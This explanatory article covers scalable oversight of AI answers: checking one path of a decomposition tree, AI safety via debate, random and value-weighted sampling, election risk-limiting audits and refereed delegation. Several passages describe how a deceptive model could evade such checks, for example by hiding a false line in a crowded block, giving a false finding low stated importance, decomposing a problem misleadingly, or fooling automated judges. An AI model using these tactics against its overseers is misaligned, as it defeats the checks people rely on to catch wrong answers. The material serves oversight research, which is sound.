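# Checking one branch of a decomposition tree to reduce the cost of oversight

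## How an overseer can check one branch instead of the whole tree

Checking one branch of a decomposition tree is a way to supervise an AI model whose answers are too large for anyone to judge directly. The tree starts with the model's answer as a single claim, called the root, and splits it into smaller claims, which split again until each is small enough to check directly. These smallest claims are the leaves, and every claim in the tree is a node. The tree for a large answer can have thousands or millions of nodes, and checking them all may take more work than the answer is worth. The overseer, the person or trusted model that judges the answer, can instead follow a single path from the root to one leaf, checking that leaf and every combining step on the way. A combining step is the inference from a group of smaller claims to the larger claim above them.

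The model may produce an answer, such as a budget total or a diagnosis, in one pass using whatever shortcuts it learned in training, and someone can build the tree afterwards just to evaluate that answer. This keeps the model fast. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than treating the problem as a whole. If the model had to work through the tree for every question, it would do that extra work every time. If only evaluation uses the tree, the extra work is needed only when somebody checks an answer.

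The alternative is to make the model work in visible steps. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a tutorial for programmers, calls such systems process-based because people supervise each reasoning step, and contrasts them with outcome-based systems, where people supervise only the final result. A tree built after the fact can show that the answer is right, but unlike a process-based system, it doesn't record how the model reached that answer.

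### Where the idea comes from

The idea grew out of work by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, and by Ought, a non-profit research group. The project page for Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts with a thought experiment in which someone has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. They can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who each get fifteen minutes too but run so fast that they reply immediately. If every copy can call on 100 more, the second level of the tree has 10,000 workers and the third has a million. Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for reasoning that people have split this way into small, mostly independent tasks, whose workers never see the big picture.

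In a talk on the project, Ought (2018) gave adding up a list of numbers as one of the simplest cases. Some of the other trees were far too large to run, but Ought never meant to run them. A trained model would instead learn to imitate their output with a fraction of the work.

Christiano and his co-authors turned this into a training method called iterated amplification. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains to predict the combined answer directly. Over successive rounds, the model comes to approximate a huge tree that nobody has built. Each round performs a single step of decomposition, so the training signal still comes from small pieces of the tree. At the end the developers discard the decomposition, and the model may have learned to solve the task in a completely different way.

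Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. Running the decompositions directly would have been inefficient on all five, but the trained models learned the tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the true answers. The method needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of example answers. The experiments used a hand-written algorithm in place of a person, so they didn't show whether people can decompose messier problems.

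The idea of checking a single path comes from debate, a procedure in which two models argue opposing sides and a judge decides between them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) observed that the full reason for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, while a debate follows only one line through it. They argued that when strong opponents choose the line, it is still evidence about the whole tree. They compared this to Go, where the best first move depends on every possible continuation, but one game between strong players still gives some indication of which moves were good.

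They also gave a case with exact arithmetic, counting the prime numbers below some very large number. One debater states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, and the count for the upper half follows by subtraction. If the total is wrong, one of the halves must be wrong too, and the other debater says which. The debaters keep halving the disputed range until a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that one test, the judge only adds and subtracts. Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI, said in an interview with Filan (2021) that this kind of debate lets an overseer "verify properties of the whole tree just by looking at one path down it".

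### A budget of 1,024 lines

Suppose a model reads a department's records and reports that its purchases cost 2,000,000 in all. The records list 1,024 line items. To build the tree, someone adds the items in groups of four, then adds the subtotals in groups of four, and so on until one total remains. The branching factor b, the number of subclaims under each claim, is 4. The depth d, the number of levels below the root, is 5, because 4⁵ = 1,024. The levels hold 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 nodes from the top down, for a total of 1,365.

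The overseer checks a leaf by comparing it with an invoice, and a combining step by adding four numbers.

| | Whole tree | One path |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,365 | 6 |
| Invoices to look up | 1,024 | 1 |
| Additions of four numbers | 341 | 5 |

Checking a path takes slightly more work than its six nodes suggest, because the overseer also has to read the neighbours of each node on the path to check the addition. The overseer reads the total and then four figures at each of five levels, or 21 in all. This work grows slowly as the budget gets larger. A full tree of depth d, with b branches at each node, has (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1) nodes, while a path has d + 1. A budget of 1,048,576 lines, also in groups of four, needs a tree of about 1.4 million nodes, but each path has only 11.

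Larger groups shorten the path but make each step longer to check. With groups of 32, the tree for the original budget has only two levels below the root, so a path has three nodes. However, each addition has 32 terms, and the overseer reads 65 figures. The saving depends on keeping each combining step small.

There is a theoretical reason to think this amount of checking is close to the minimum. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits a judge must read, from the debate and the underlying data together, to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. It proves that the judge must read at least log n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the data, and that some constant multiple of log n is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. A budget question such as "does the total exceed two million?" depends on every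 line, so the reading it requires must grow at least with the logarithm of the budget's length, and an overseer can't do with much less. The upper bound holds only when a capable opponent points to the alleged error, so an overseer who follows a random path through the same tree makes the same six checks without that guarantee.

### The descent property

A single path can be informative because of the descent property: if the root is wrong, a chain of wrong claims leads from it down to at least one local fault. A local fault is either a false leaf or a combining step that does not follow from its subclaims.

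The proof follows a search that starts at the root, which is wrong by assumption. If the root's combining step does not follow from its subclaims, that step is a local fault and the search ends. If the step does follow, at least one subclaim must be wrong, because true subclaims and a valid step would have made the root true. The search then moves to a wrong subclaim and repeats the argument there. Each move goes down one level, so after at most d moves the search has found either a bad combining step or a wrong leaf, which is itself a local fault.

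Suppose the model entered 12,500 in the budget for an item whose invoice shows 2,500, but did all its sums correctly. Every subtotal above that line, and the total at the root, is then 10,000 too high. Six claims are wrong, one at each level, and the other 1,359 are right. Only the leaf is a local fault, because each of the five sums above it is correct given the figures below it.

The property guarantees only that a wrong answer has at least one local fault somewhere in its tree, and a single fault can be hard to find when nobody knows where to look. A correct answer can also have faults in its tree. For example, an overcharge of 100 on one line and an undercharge of 100 on another are two local faults, but they cancel out and leave the total correct. Finding a fault therefore proves that the tree is defective, but not that the answer is wrong.

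The proof also depends on the overseer being able to recognise a bad combining step. A commenter on the online essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* stated this as the condition that the person checking never accepts a wrong answer when the subanswers are correct. The commenter also distinguished two hypotheses about decomposition. The strong hypothesis, which iterated amplification needs, is that people can find the right subquestions themselves. The weak hypothesis is that a suitable tree exists and people can verify each of its nodes, which is enough for debate if the debaters can find the tree.

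Addition meets the condition about as well as any operation could, but most judgments do not combine as simply. Irving and colleagues wrote that zooming in on one consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but that it was unclear whether this gives the right outcome in general.

### When every node looks right and the root is wrong

The condition can fail even in the budget. Suppose lines 17 and 803 refer to the same purchase and cite the same invoice for 3,200. Each line matches its invoice. The root's four subtotals cover lines 1–256, 257–512, 513–768 and 769–1,024, so the two lines are in different blocks, and each subtotal is the correct cost of the purchases in its block. The four subtotals add up to the reported total, but that total is 3,200 too high because the department made the purchase only once.

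Checking all 1,365 nodes one at a time would not help here, because the overseer would pass every one of them. The bad step is at the top, so it lies on every path and the overseer always sees it. Strictly, the descent property still holds, because this step has a local fault. It infers the total cost of the purchases from the costs of the blocks, which is valid only if no purchase appears in two blocks. But that missing premise concerns how distant parts of the tree relate to each other, and the decomposition dropped that information when it split the list into blocks. The overseer needs a fault that is visible from inside the node, which is a stronger requirement than the proof makes obvious.

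Something similar happened when Ought (2020) asked people to judge arguments about film reviews one step at a time. One false root claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The support for it was real quotations from the review, which called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats". A judge who sees only those words may reasonably picture teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The rest of the review makes this fairly clear, for instance by mentioning that one of them is a college graduate. Ought reports that in such cases a claim could look more than 60 percent likely given the quotation and less than 10 percent likely given the full text.

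A second expert could add rebuttals, but only as short quotations, and the context needed to correct the impression was often scattered across the review. At one pass mark, nine of the 49 trees had a false root claim that got through every step. The experiment was exploratory and its scores changed a lot with the pass mark, so the examples are more useful than the count, which should not be read as a failure rate.

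The film case could be an accident of careless quotation, but a model can do the same thing on purpose to win. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debates between people over physics problems, reports that dishonest debaters often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true. The error was in the choice of pieces, and honest debaters did badly when they attacked the pieces one by one.

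Adding the missing premise to the tree partly fixes the problem. The budget's root could have a fifth subclaim, that no two lines cite the same invoice. Its subtree would sort the lines by invoice number and check that no two adjacent lines share one. This catches duplicates only because someone anticipated them. It would miss an invoice in another currency or one that the supplier later cancelled, and it seems unlikely that anyone could list every such premise in advance for a question less well defined than a budget.

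### Choosing the path, and using the result

Even if the tree is sound and its faults are visible, the overseer still has to pick a path. One way is to choose one of the four subclaims at random at each level until reaching a leaf. This requires no second model and no skill, but if only one line out of 1,024 is wrong, a random path will nearly always miss it.

The other way is to let an opponent choose the path. In the example with the inflated invoice, a second model that has done the sums itself can name the wrong block, then the wrong group inside it, and reach the line and invoice in five choices. In slides for a conference talk, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe this as a division of labour in which the debaters understand the full tree and the human verifies one path. The overseer makes the same six checks as on a random path, where a clean result is rather weak evidence about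 the other 1,359 nodes. If an opponent chose the path, a clean result means that somebody with a reason to find a fault looked for one and could not produce it, which is good evidence if the opponent was competent and poor evidence otherwise. Barnes likewise told Filan that a debater's win supports its answer only if the other side played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms.

How much that matters depends on what the check is for. An overseer approving a particular budget needs a high chance of catching an error in it. An overseer training a model sees many answers, and a check that misses most errors may still change what the model learns if the penalty for the ones it catches is large enough. Barnes presented debate as mainly a tool for training. She said a single debate gives no particular reason to trust the answer, and the hope is that a model trained for long enough to win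 debates ends up giving correct answers. Irving and colleagues designed the procedure with this use in mind, so the models can state their answers without a debate once training is over. Someone who then asks the model for a budget total gets a fast answer with no tree or checked path behind it, and relies entirely on what the model learned from earlier checks.

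## What a randomly chosen branch can detect

An overseer who picks one of the b subclaims at random at each level reaches a particular node at depth k with probability b⁻ᵏ, because the path must take the right branch k times in a row. If the tree has only one local fault, at depth k, this is also the chance of finding it. In the budget, a bad sum at the root lies on every path, a bad sum one level down lies on a quarter of them, and a single false line at depth 5 lies on one in 1,024.

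A false line makes the subtotals above it wrong, but this does not improve these odds, because each subtotal is still the correct sum of the figures below it. A quarter of random paths go through the block that contains the line entered as 12,500 instead of 2,500, but only the path that ends at that line exposes the error.

The detection probability p is the chance that one check exposes a fault that is present. When the only faults are false lines, p is simply the share of lines that are false. With 51 false lines out of 1,024, for example, it is about 5 percent. A path misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent paths all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them finds a fault is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5 percent, 59 paths bring this to 95 percent. A single fault takes far more work unless it is near the top of the tree:

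| Depth of the only fault | Chance that one path finds it | Paths needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the root's sum) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 11 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 47 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 191 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 766 |
| 5 (a line) | 1/1,024 | 3,067 |

The whole tree has only 1,365 nodes, so checking 3,067 paths would mostly repeat earlier work. If the overseer draws lines without repeats, the chance of finding the false one equals the share of lines checked, so a 95 percent chance requires checking 973 of the 1,024. That is nearly the same amount of checking, since 3,067 draws with repeats cover about 973 different lines on average. Either way, the saving disappears. The same calculation applies when election auditors look for one bad batch of ballots. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes an audit that counted 12 of 16 batches by hand and still had a 25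 percent chance of missing a single bad one.

In training, large penalties can make up for such rare checks. Some encodings also spread one error across so many leaves that a random check will probably find it. But neither method helps someone decide whether to approve a single ordinary budget.

The chance of checking a given line also depends on the shape of the tree. In the budget, every line is equally likely to be checked because every node has four branches and every line is at the same depth. If one of the root's four blocks held 900 lines and another held only one, a random path would reach the lone line a quarter of the time, but a given line in the crowded block only about once in 3,600 tries. A model that builds its own tree could therefore hide a false line by putting it in a crowded block. The overseer can prevent this by choosing each branch with a probability proportional to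 the number of lines below it, which makes all lines equally likely to be checked again.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the overseer follows 100 random paths and finds nothing wrong. If 3 percent of the lines were false, this would happen slightly less than 5 percent of the time, and it would happen even less often if more were false. The largest share of faults that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence after n clean paths is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. For example, a complication that has not occurred in 100 patients may still have a rate of up to 3 percent.

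After 100 clean paths, the overseer can state with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 30 of the budget's 1,024 lines are false, but not that none are. Getting the bound below one line takes about three thousand clean paths, the same number it takes to find a single false line.

The 95 percent confidence level describes the procedure. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the exact bound for software that detects AI-written text, points out that this level is not the probability that the true rate is low. The bound also requires a sample size fixed in advance, so an overseer who keeps sampling until the results look good needs a different method.

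To turn a clean sample into a probability, the overseer needs a prior opinion about the budget. Suppose they think it equally likely that the budget has no false lines or exactly one. One hundred clean paths lower the probability of the false line from 50 percent to about 48 percent. If they instead think it equally likely that no lines are false or that 5 percent are, the same hundred paths lower the probability of false lines from 50 percent to below 1 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out this contrast for safety tests of AI models. On a test of 520 prompts, a run with no harmful outputs multiplies the odds that the harm rate is 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent by almost 14. It multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent by only 1.3.

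An overseer also needs more checks per answer to keep the same overall confidence across many answers. According to *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), 29 clean checks can bound one error rate at 10 percent, but bounding ten error rates at once with the same overall confidence takes 51 for each. An overseer who approves ten budgets and wants all ten bounds to hold therefore needs 51 clean checks per budget.

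These figures all assume that the overseer recognises a false line whenever a path reaches it. If they recognise only 80 percent of false lines, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard from the American regulator PCAOB, distinguishes sampling risk, which shrinks as the sample grows, from the risk that an auditor examines a misstatement without noticing it. The second risk remains even if the auditor examines everything. The purchase that the budget counts twice is an example of this risk, since both of its lines match the invoice.

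A cautious overseer can allow in the calculation for reviewers who fail to recognise misbehaviour when they see it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) relies on its reviewers to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appears at least ten times in the sample. With that threshold, the rule of three becomes roughly a rule of sixteen for a single kind of misbehaviour, because a behaviour needs an expected count of about 16 to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least ten times.

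### Choosing branches by their value

A bound on the number of false lines does little to limit the amount of money involved, because the 30 lines that might be false could be for stationery or could be the 30 largest contracts. Auditors deal with this by sampling dollars instead of lines, a method called monetary-unit sampling. The National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* traces it to Kenneth Stringer, who began working on the problem at the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells in the late 1950s. Audit samples often contained no errors, and one of the usual formulas then gave a margin of error of zero, as if the auditor had proved the accounts perfect.

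On a tree, the overseer applies the method by choosing each branch with probability proportional to its claimed value. Suppose the claimed values are 2,000,000 for the root, 600,000 for one block, and 150,000 for a group in that block. The path enters the block with probability 0.3 and continues into the group with probability 0.25, so it reaches the group with probability 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, which is 150,000 divided by 2,000,000. The intermediate subtotals cancel in the same way all the way down, so a path ends at a given line with probability equal to that line's share of the claimed total, whatever the shape of the tree. This requires the sums to be right, which the overseer checks by adding up the figures at each node before choosing among them.

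Suppose one line is a fictitious purchase of 100,000. A path chosen uniformly reaches it with probability 1/1,024, while a path weighted by value reaches it with probability 0.05. The overseer needs 59 weighted paths for a 95 percent chance of finding it. That means checking at most 59 invoices and 139 different additions, compared with 1,024 invoices and 341 additions for the whole tree. For a budget of a million lines with the same share of fictitious spending, the overseer would still need to check only 59 invoices. The smaller error, a line that reads 12,500 instead of 2,500, is harder to find. A weighted path reaches it with probability 1/160, so the overseer needs 478 paths for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

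Weighting also lets a clean result limit how large the overstatement could be. As long as no line can be overstated by more than its recorded amount, the chance of reaching an overstated line is at least the overstated share of the total. Fifty-nine clean paths therefore bound the overstatement at about 5 percent of the budget, or 100,000, whether the model put the false spending in one line or spread it over a hundred.

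Auditors can catch large items more reliably by laying all the lines end to end and picking dollars at equal intervals from a random starting point. With an interval of 100,000, twenty picks cover the budget, and a line of 100,000 must contain one of them. If the same amount is scattered over small lines, the picks might miss them all.

The auditor could instead start with the largest line and work down. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) notes that this is the best strategy for an auditor who wants to be certain that the unchecked remainder is small, but that random sampling can stop much earlier if the auditor accepts a small chance of error. If all 1,024 lines were the same size, the auditor would have to check 973 invoices to leave less than 5 percent of the money unchecked.

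Weighting by claimed value works badly for understated items. If the model enters a purchase of 100,000 as 1,000, a weighted path reaches that line once in 2,000 tries, about half as often as a uniform path would. If the model leaves the purchase out, no path reaches it. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) publishes for audits of federal agencies, therefore recommends the method mainly for overstatement. To look for omissions, auditors sample from a different source. PCAOB's standard gives the example of later cash payments, which can reveal purchases missing from the recorded debts. For the budget, the overseer could draw payments from the department's bank statements and check that each one has a line.

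The method is strong against overstatement because the more false spending the model adds to the total, the more likely the overseer is to check that spending. Most claims have no built-in weight like an amount of money. If a medical diagnosis rests on a thousand findings and the model states how important each one is, it can give the false finding a low importance so that the overseer is unlikely to check it.

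The overseer could take the weights from another source, such as a second model that rates how suspicious each claim looks. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) tried something similar on responses from language models, using an automated judge's confidence to decide which ones a human should review. The aim was to keep the share of unsafe responses that escaped review below a chosen limit. On a set of 7,040 responses, the results were close to the limit. On another set, which included attacks designed to fool automated judges, two of the methods went slightly over it. An overseer has to expect similar attempts to mislead the source of the weights from a model that is hiding something.

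### Risk limits in election audits

Election auditors use random samples of ballots to support a precise statement about the top claim, that the reported winner won. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, describe a procedure that keeps drawing ballots until the evidence is strong enough or the auditors have counted every ballot by hand. Its risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full count when the reported outcome is wrong, whether because of a software bug, a voter's mistake or fraud. With a limit of 10 percent, the audit corrects a wrong outcome at least 90 percent of the time. The chance that the final outcome is wrong also depends on how likely the reported outcome was to be wrong before the audit, so the risk limit alone doesn't determine it.

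In one of their examples, 10,000 people vote, and the machines report 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. The auditors draw paper ballots at random and compare each one with the machine's reading of it. If the reported winner did not really win, machine errors must have inflated the margin by at least 500 votes. An error on one ballot can inflate it by at most two votes, when the machine reads a vote for the runner-up as a vote for the winner. A wrong outcome therefore requires errors on at least 250 ballots, or 2.5 percent of the total. If 250 ballots have errors, the chance of drawing 91 ballots without finding one is just under 10 percent.

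Lindeman and Stark's rule requires slightly more ballots. If the audit finds no discrepancies, it can stop after 4.8/m ballots, where m is the reported margin divided by the number of ballots cast. Here m is 5 percent, so the audit needs 96 ballots. The extra ballots allow it to tolerate an error. *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) gives the general formula, in which the auditors choose a tolerance parameter beforehand. At its lowest setting, one ballot switched from the loser to the winner would force a full hand count. At the setting that gives 4.8, such a ballot adds 140 ballots to the required sample in this example, and an error that inflates the margin by a single vote adds 28.

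The number of ballots cast affects the sample size only through the percentage margin, so a contest with ten million ballots and a 5 percent margin also needs just 96 draws. In 2011 auditors in Merced County, California, confirmed two city contests by examining 198 of 7,120 ballots, all of which matched. But if the margin in the 10,000-ballot example were a single vote, the rule would require 48,000 draws, and the auditors would do better to count every ballot. An overseer looking for one false line in a budget is in the same position.

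Much of this depends on how election officials have set up vote counting. The paper ballots provide a reliable answer for each leaf, as long as nobody has altered or lost any. Before sampling, the auditors check that all the subtotals add up to the reported totals, which amounts to checking every combining step in the tree. They also need an accurate list of where the ballots are and a random seed that observers can verify. In Merced, the four people present each contributed two digits to the seed.

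The list also keeps understatement from going undetected, as it can in a financial audit. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) explains that auditors can treat a record with no matching ballot as if the ballot held a vote for the loser, and that the limit holds as long as there are at least as many records as ballots. If an official deletes records to hide votes, the list will have fewer records than there are ballots.

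The cap of two votes per ballot matters most, because it means that a wrong outcome requires a minimum number of faults. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) extends this to audits of whole precincts, which require an upper limit on the possible error in each precinct. It adds that drawing precincts with probability proportional to those limits would make election audits similar to monetary-unit sampling, although giving ballots unequal chances of selection might raise legal objections.

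A budget can meet the requirement if the overseer accepts a less exact claim. The claim that purchases cost exactly 2,000,000 is false if one line is wrong by a dollar. If the overseer only needs to know that the total is overstated by less than 100,000, the claim is false only when at least 5 percent of the money is in overstated lines. Checking 45 weighted paths and finding no errors then supports the claim at a 10 percent risk limit.

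A diagnosis may have no such cap, since a single false finding, such as a missed allergy, can make the recommended treatment dangerous even if every other finding is true. There may also be no equivalent of the full hand count if the tree is too large for anyone to check in full. The overseer can reject the answer whenever a checked path contains a fault. This still limits the chance of accepting a wrong answer, but it also means rejecting some correct answers whose trees contain harmless mistakes.

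## Letting an opponent choose the branch

A judge who checks random paths needs about three thousand attempts for a 95 percent chance of finding the one false line in the budget. If the model defending the budget debates an opponent that has added up the same invoices, the opponent can lead the judge to that line on the first attempt.

Suppose the defender entered line 299 as 12,500 instead of 2,500. The defender reports a total of 2,000,000, and the opponent, having done the sums itself, says 1,990,000. The defender then has to state the four subtotals that make up the total: 480,000, 600,000, 510,000 and 410,000. The opponent agrees with three of them but has 590,000 for the second block, so it names that block. The defender splits the 600,000 into four smaller subtotals, the opponent again names the one that differs from its own, and they continue until a single line is left.

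| Opponent's move | Lines in dispute | Defender's figure | Opponent's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1–1,024 | 2,000,000 | 1,990,000 |
| 1 | 257–512 | 600,000 | 590,000 |
| 2 | 257–320 | 150,000 | 140,000 |
| 3 | 289–304 | 52,000 | 42,000 |
| 4 | 297–300 | 21,000 | 11,000 |
| 5 | 299 | 12,500 | 2,500 |

The judge looks up the invoice for line 299, finds 2,500 and rules for the opponent.

At any level, the opponent can also object that the four figures do not add up to the figure above them. The judge then does that addition and the debate ends. With this rule the judge makes only one check, of either a leaf or an addition, instead of the six checks on a full path. A cautious judge might still do all five additions, because doing so takes little effort and would catch a wrong sum that the opponent overlooked.

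A perfect opponent always beats a defender who reports a wrong total, because of the descent property. If the defender's figure at some node is wrong, either the addition is wrong or at least one of the four figures below it is. The opponent can tell which, so each move either ends the debate or leaves the defender with another wrong figure one level down. After at most d moves there are no levels left. If all the defender's figures are right, every challenge ends at a correct sum or a line that matches its invoice, and the opponent loses. The defender therefore does best by reporting the correct total with correct subtotals. A defender whose total is correct only because two errors cancel out can still lose over a subtotal.

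### An opponent who is right 90 percent of the time

Under the rules that Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater who switches to another line of argument concedes. Otherwise the opponent could contest one block after another until the judge had checked the whole tree. But the rule also means that an opponent who chooses the wrong block loses. If that block's subtotal is correct, everything below it may be correct too, and the debate will never reach the false line in another block.

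An opponent who picks correctly with probability q at each of d levels reaches the fault with probability qᵈ. At q = 0.9 and five levels, the probability is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

| Chance of a correct pick at each level | 5 levels (1,024 lines) | 10 levels (1,048,576 lines) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (random) | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% |

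The 90 percent opponent is about 600 times as likely as a random path to find the false line, but still misses it in two debates out of five. Suppose a judge starts out thinking that one false line is as likely as none. If the opponent finds no false line in a single debate, the probability that there is one falls from 50 percent to 29 percent. If the judge instead checks a hundred random paths and finds no false line, it falls only to about 48 percent.

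Four such debates would lower it to about 3 percent if the opponent's mistakes were independent, but a model that misjudged a block once will probably misjudge it again. Assuming the same accuracy at every level is also a simplification. The error of 10,000 is only 0.5 percent of the total, while the defender's figure at line 299 is five times the true one. An opponent who estimates instead of adding would therefore be least accurate at the top of the tree, where choosing the wrong branch does the most harm.

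Larger groups reduce the number of picks. With groups of 32, the tree has two levels, and an opponent who was still right on 90 percent of picks would succeed in 81 percent of debates. But finding a wrong figure among 32 is presumably harder than finding one among four.

The defender can also improve its odds by putting a false figure where it expects the opponent to make a mistake. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways the weaker one can't refute. To address this, they propose having one network play both sides. They also suggest showing each debater the other's internal activations, which would make a deliberate lie easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to prove to the judge. Neither measure helps when no debater can find the fault.

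### What perfect debaters can prove to a limited judge

The budget is an easy case, since the overseer could add up all 1,024 lines in an afternoon. To find out how far the method extends in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

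On its own, this judge can answer questions in the class P, which a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. With one debater to supply evidence, it can also answer questions in NP, where a correct answer may be hard to find but is easy to check. Adding an opponent who can reply extends the range again. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. If the judge can compare any two destinations, the first debater is sure to win only by naming the best one, since the second will otherwise name a better one. But the judge may not know enough to compare them. Bali looks better until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second then replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. With each added move, the judge can settle questions that depend on one more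 layer of replies.

If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate decides every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps.

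A short debate can settle such a long computation by repeatedly halving it, as in the debate about counting primes. Suppose a simulation runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than any real computer could carry out. The defender describes the simulation's state at the midpoint of each disputed stretch, and after 100 halvings a single step remains, which the judge can check. Each description is short enough to read because the computation uses only a polynomial amount of memory.

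The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A debater needs only 341 additions to defend the budget, but it would have to run half of a simulation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps to state the correct midpoint. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) studies protocols in which the honest debater needs to do only a polynomial amount of work. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem also covers only optimal play. They hope that debaters who play almost optimally will not try to mislead the judge, even if they sometimes miss arguments, but say that this is "far from a solid argument".

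The judge in the theorem also never makes a mistake, and debate relies on this more heavily than random checking does. Suppose the judge would misread ten of the 1,024 invoices. A random path ends at one of them about once in a hundred tries, but a dishonest opponent who knows which ones can lead every debate to one of them and beat a defender whose budget is entirely correct. Irving and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small test with images of handwritten digits, where successful lies were concentrated on a few digits that the judge was easily persuaded to see.

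Human judges may also reject a premise that both debaters accept, because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. One proposed remedy is a majority vote among several judges. If three judges each make a mistake 10 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 3 percent of the time. But a skilled debater would look for a mistake that all three share.

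### Two servers and a referee

Complexity theorists had studied a similar arrangement, called refereed games, since the 1980s. A weak referee questions two powerful parties who argue for opposite answers, and one of them is honest. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, summarise the main result, by Feige and Kilian. When the referee can exchange private messages with each side, it can decide every problem in PSPACE with a single round of questions. With polynomially many rounds, it can decide every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, a class that contains PSPACE. In basic debate, each side sees everything the other says, so the judge can't question either one privately.

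Canetti, Riva and Rothblum turned the idea into a practical method for renting computing power. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a client gives the same job to several servers and is guaranteed to find the right answer if at least one of them is honest. The researchers built a prototype, Quin, that worked on ordinary Windows programs, and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

The servers only have to report what they computed, not look for errors in each other's work. The referee finds their first disagreement by bisection, repeatedly halving the range where it must lie. In the budget, the two models would keep a running total as they went through the lines. Both start at zero and their totals differ after line 1,024, so the referee asks for their totals after line 512. These also differ, so the disagreement began in the first half. The totals match after line 256 and differ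 after line 384. After ten questions, the referee knows that they match after line 298 and differ after line 299, so it checks only the invoice for line 299.

For a general computation, the parties compare the complete state of a computer's memory after a given number of steps. The state is far too large to send, so they exchange hashes, short fingerprints for which nobody can in practice find two different states that match. The referee finds a step where the parties' hashes agree before it and differ after it. One party then supplies the pieces of memory that the step uses, and the referee carries out the step and checks whether the result matches that party's next hash. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) sets out this procedure.

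The referee must also check that those pieces of memory are genuine. The fingerprint of the whole memory is the root of another tree, called a Merkle tree, in which each node is the fingerprint of the two below it. To confirm one word of memory, the referee recomputes the fingerprints on the path from that word to the root, using only the siblings of the nodes on the path. The number of fingerprints the referee compares or recomputes grows logarithmically with the length of the computation and the size of its memory. A computation of about a trillion steps takes 40 halvings.

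This method largely removes the risk of following the wrong branch. The referee chooses which half to follow by comparing fingerprints, so an honest server can't choose the wrong one. In effect, the server's accuracy is 1 at every level, as long as it ran the program correctly. However, the method requires an exact program that gives the same result every time. Irving and colleagues describe how, when a simulation includes random noise, a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that each step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Halving will then never find a faulty step. One way to prevent this is to fix the random numbers in advance.

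The method also misses errors that both models make. If both count the same purchase twice, their running totals agree at every step, and the referee never checks that purchase.

Many questions about AI systems aren't stated as a program that two parties can run step by step. *Refereed Learning* (2025) considers a weak verifier who wants to test the properties of a black-box model with the help of two competing provers, one of them honest. Existing refereed protocols did not seem to apply directly, so *Refereed Learning* develops new ones.

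### Disputes on blockchains

These methods have been used most on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. On Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs, every computer repeats each calculation to check it, so the network can run only small ones. This makes Ethereum a good example of a reliable judge with very little computing time.

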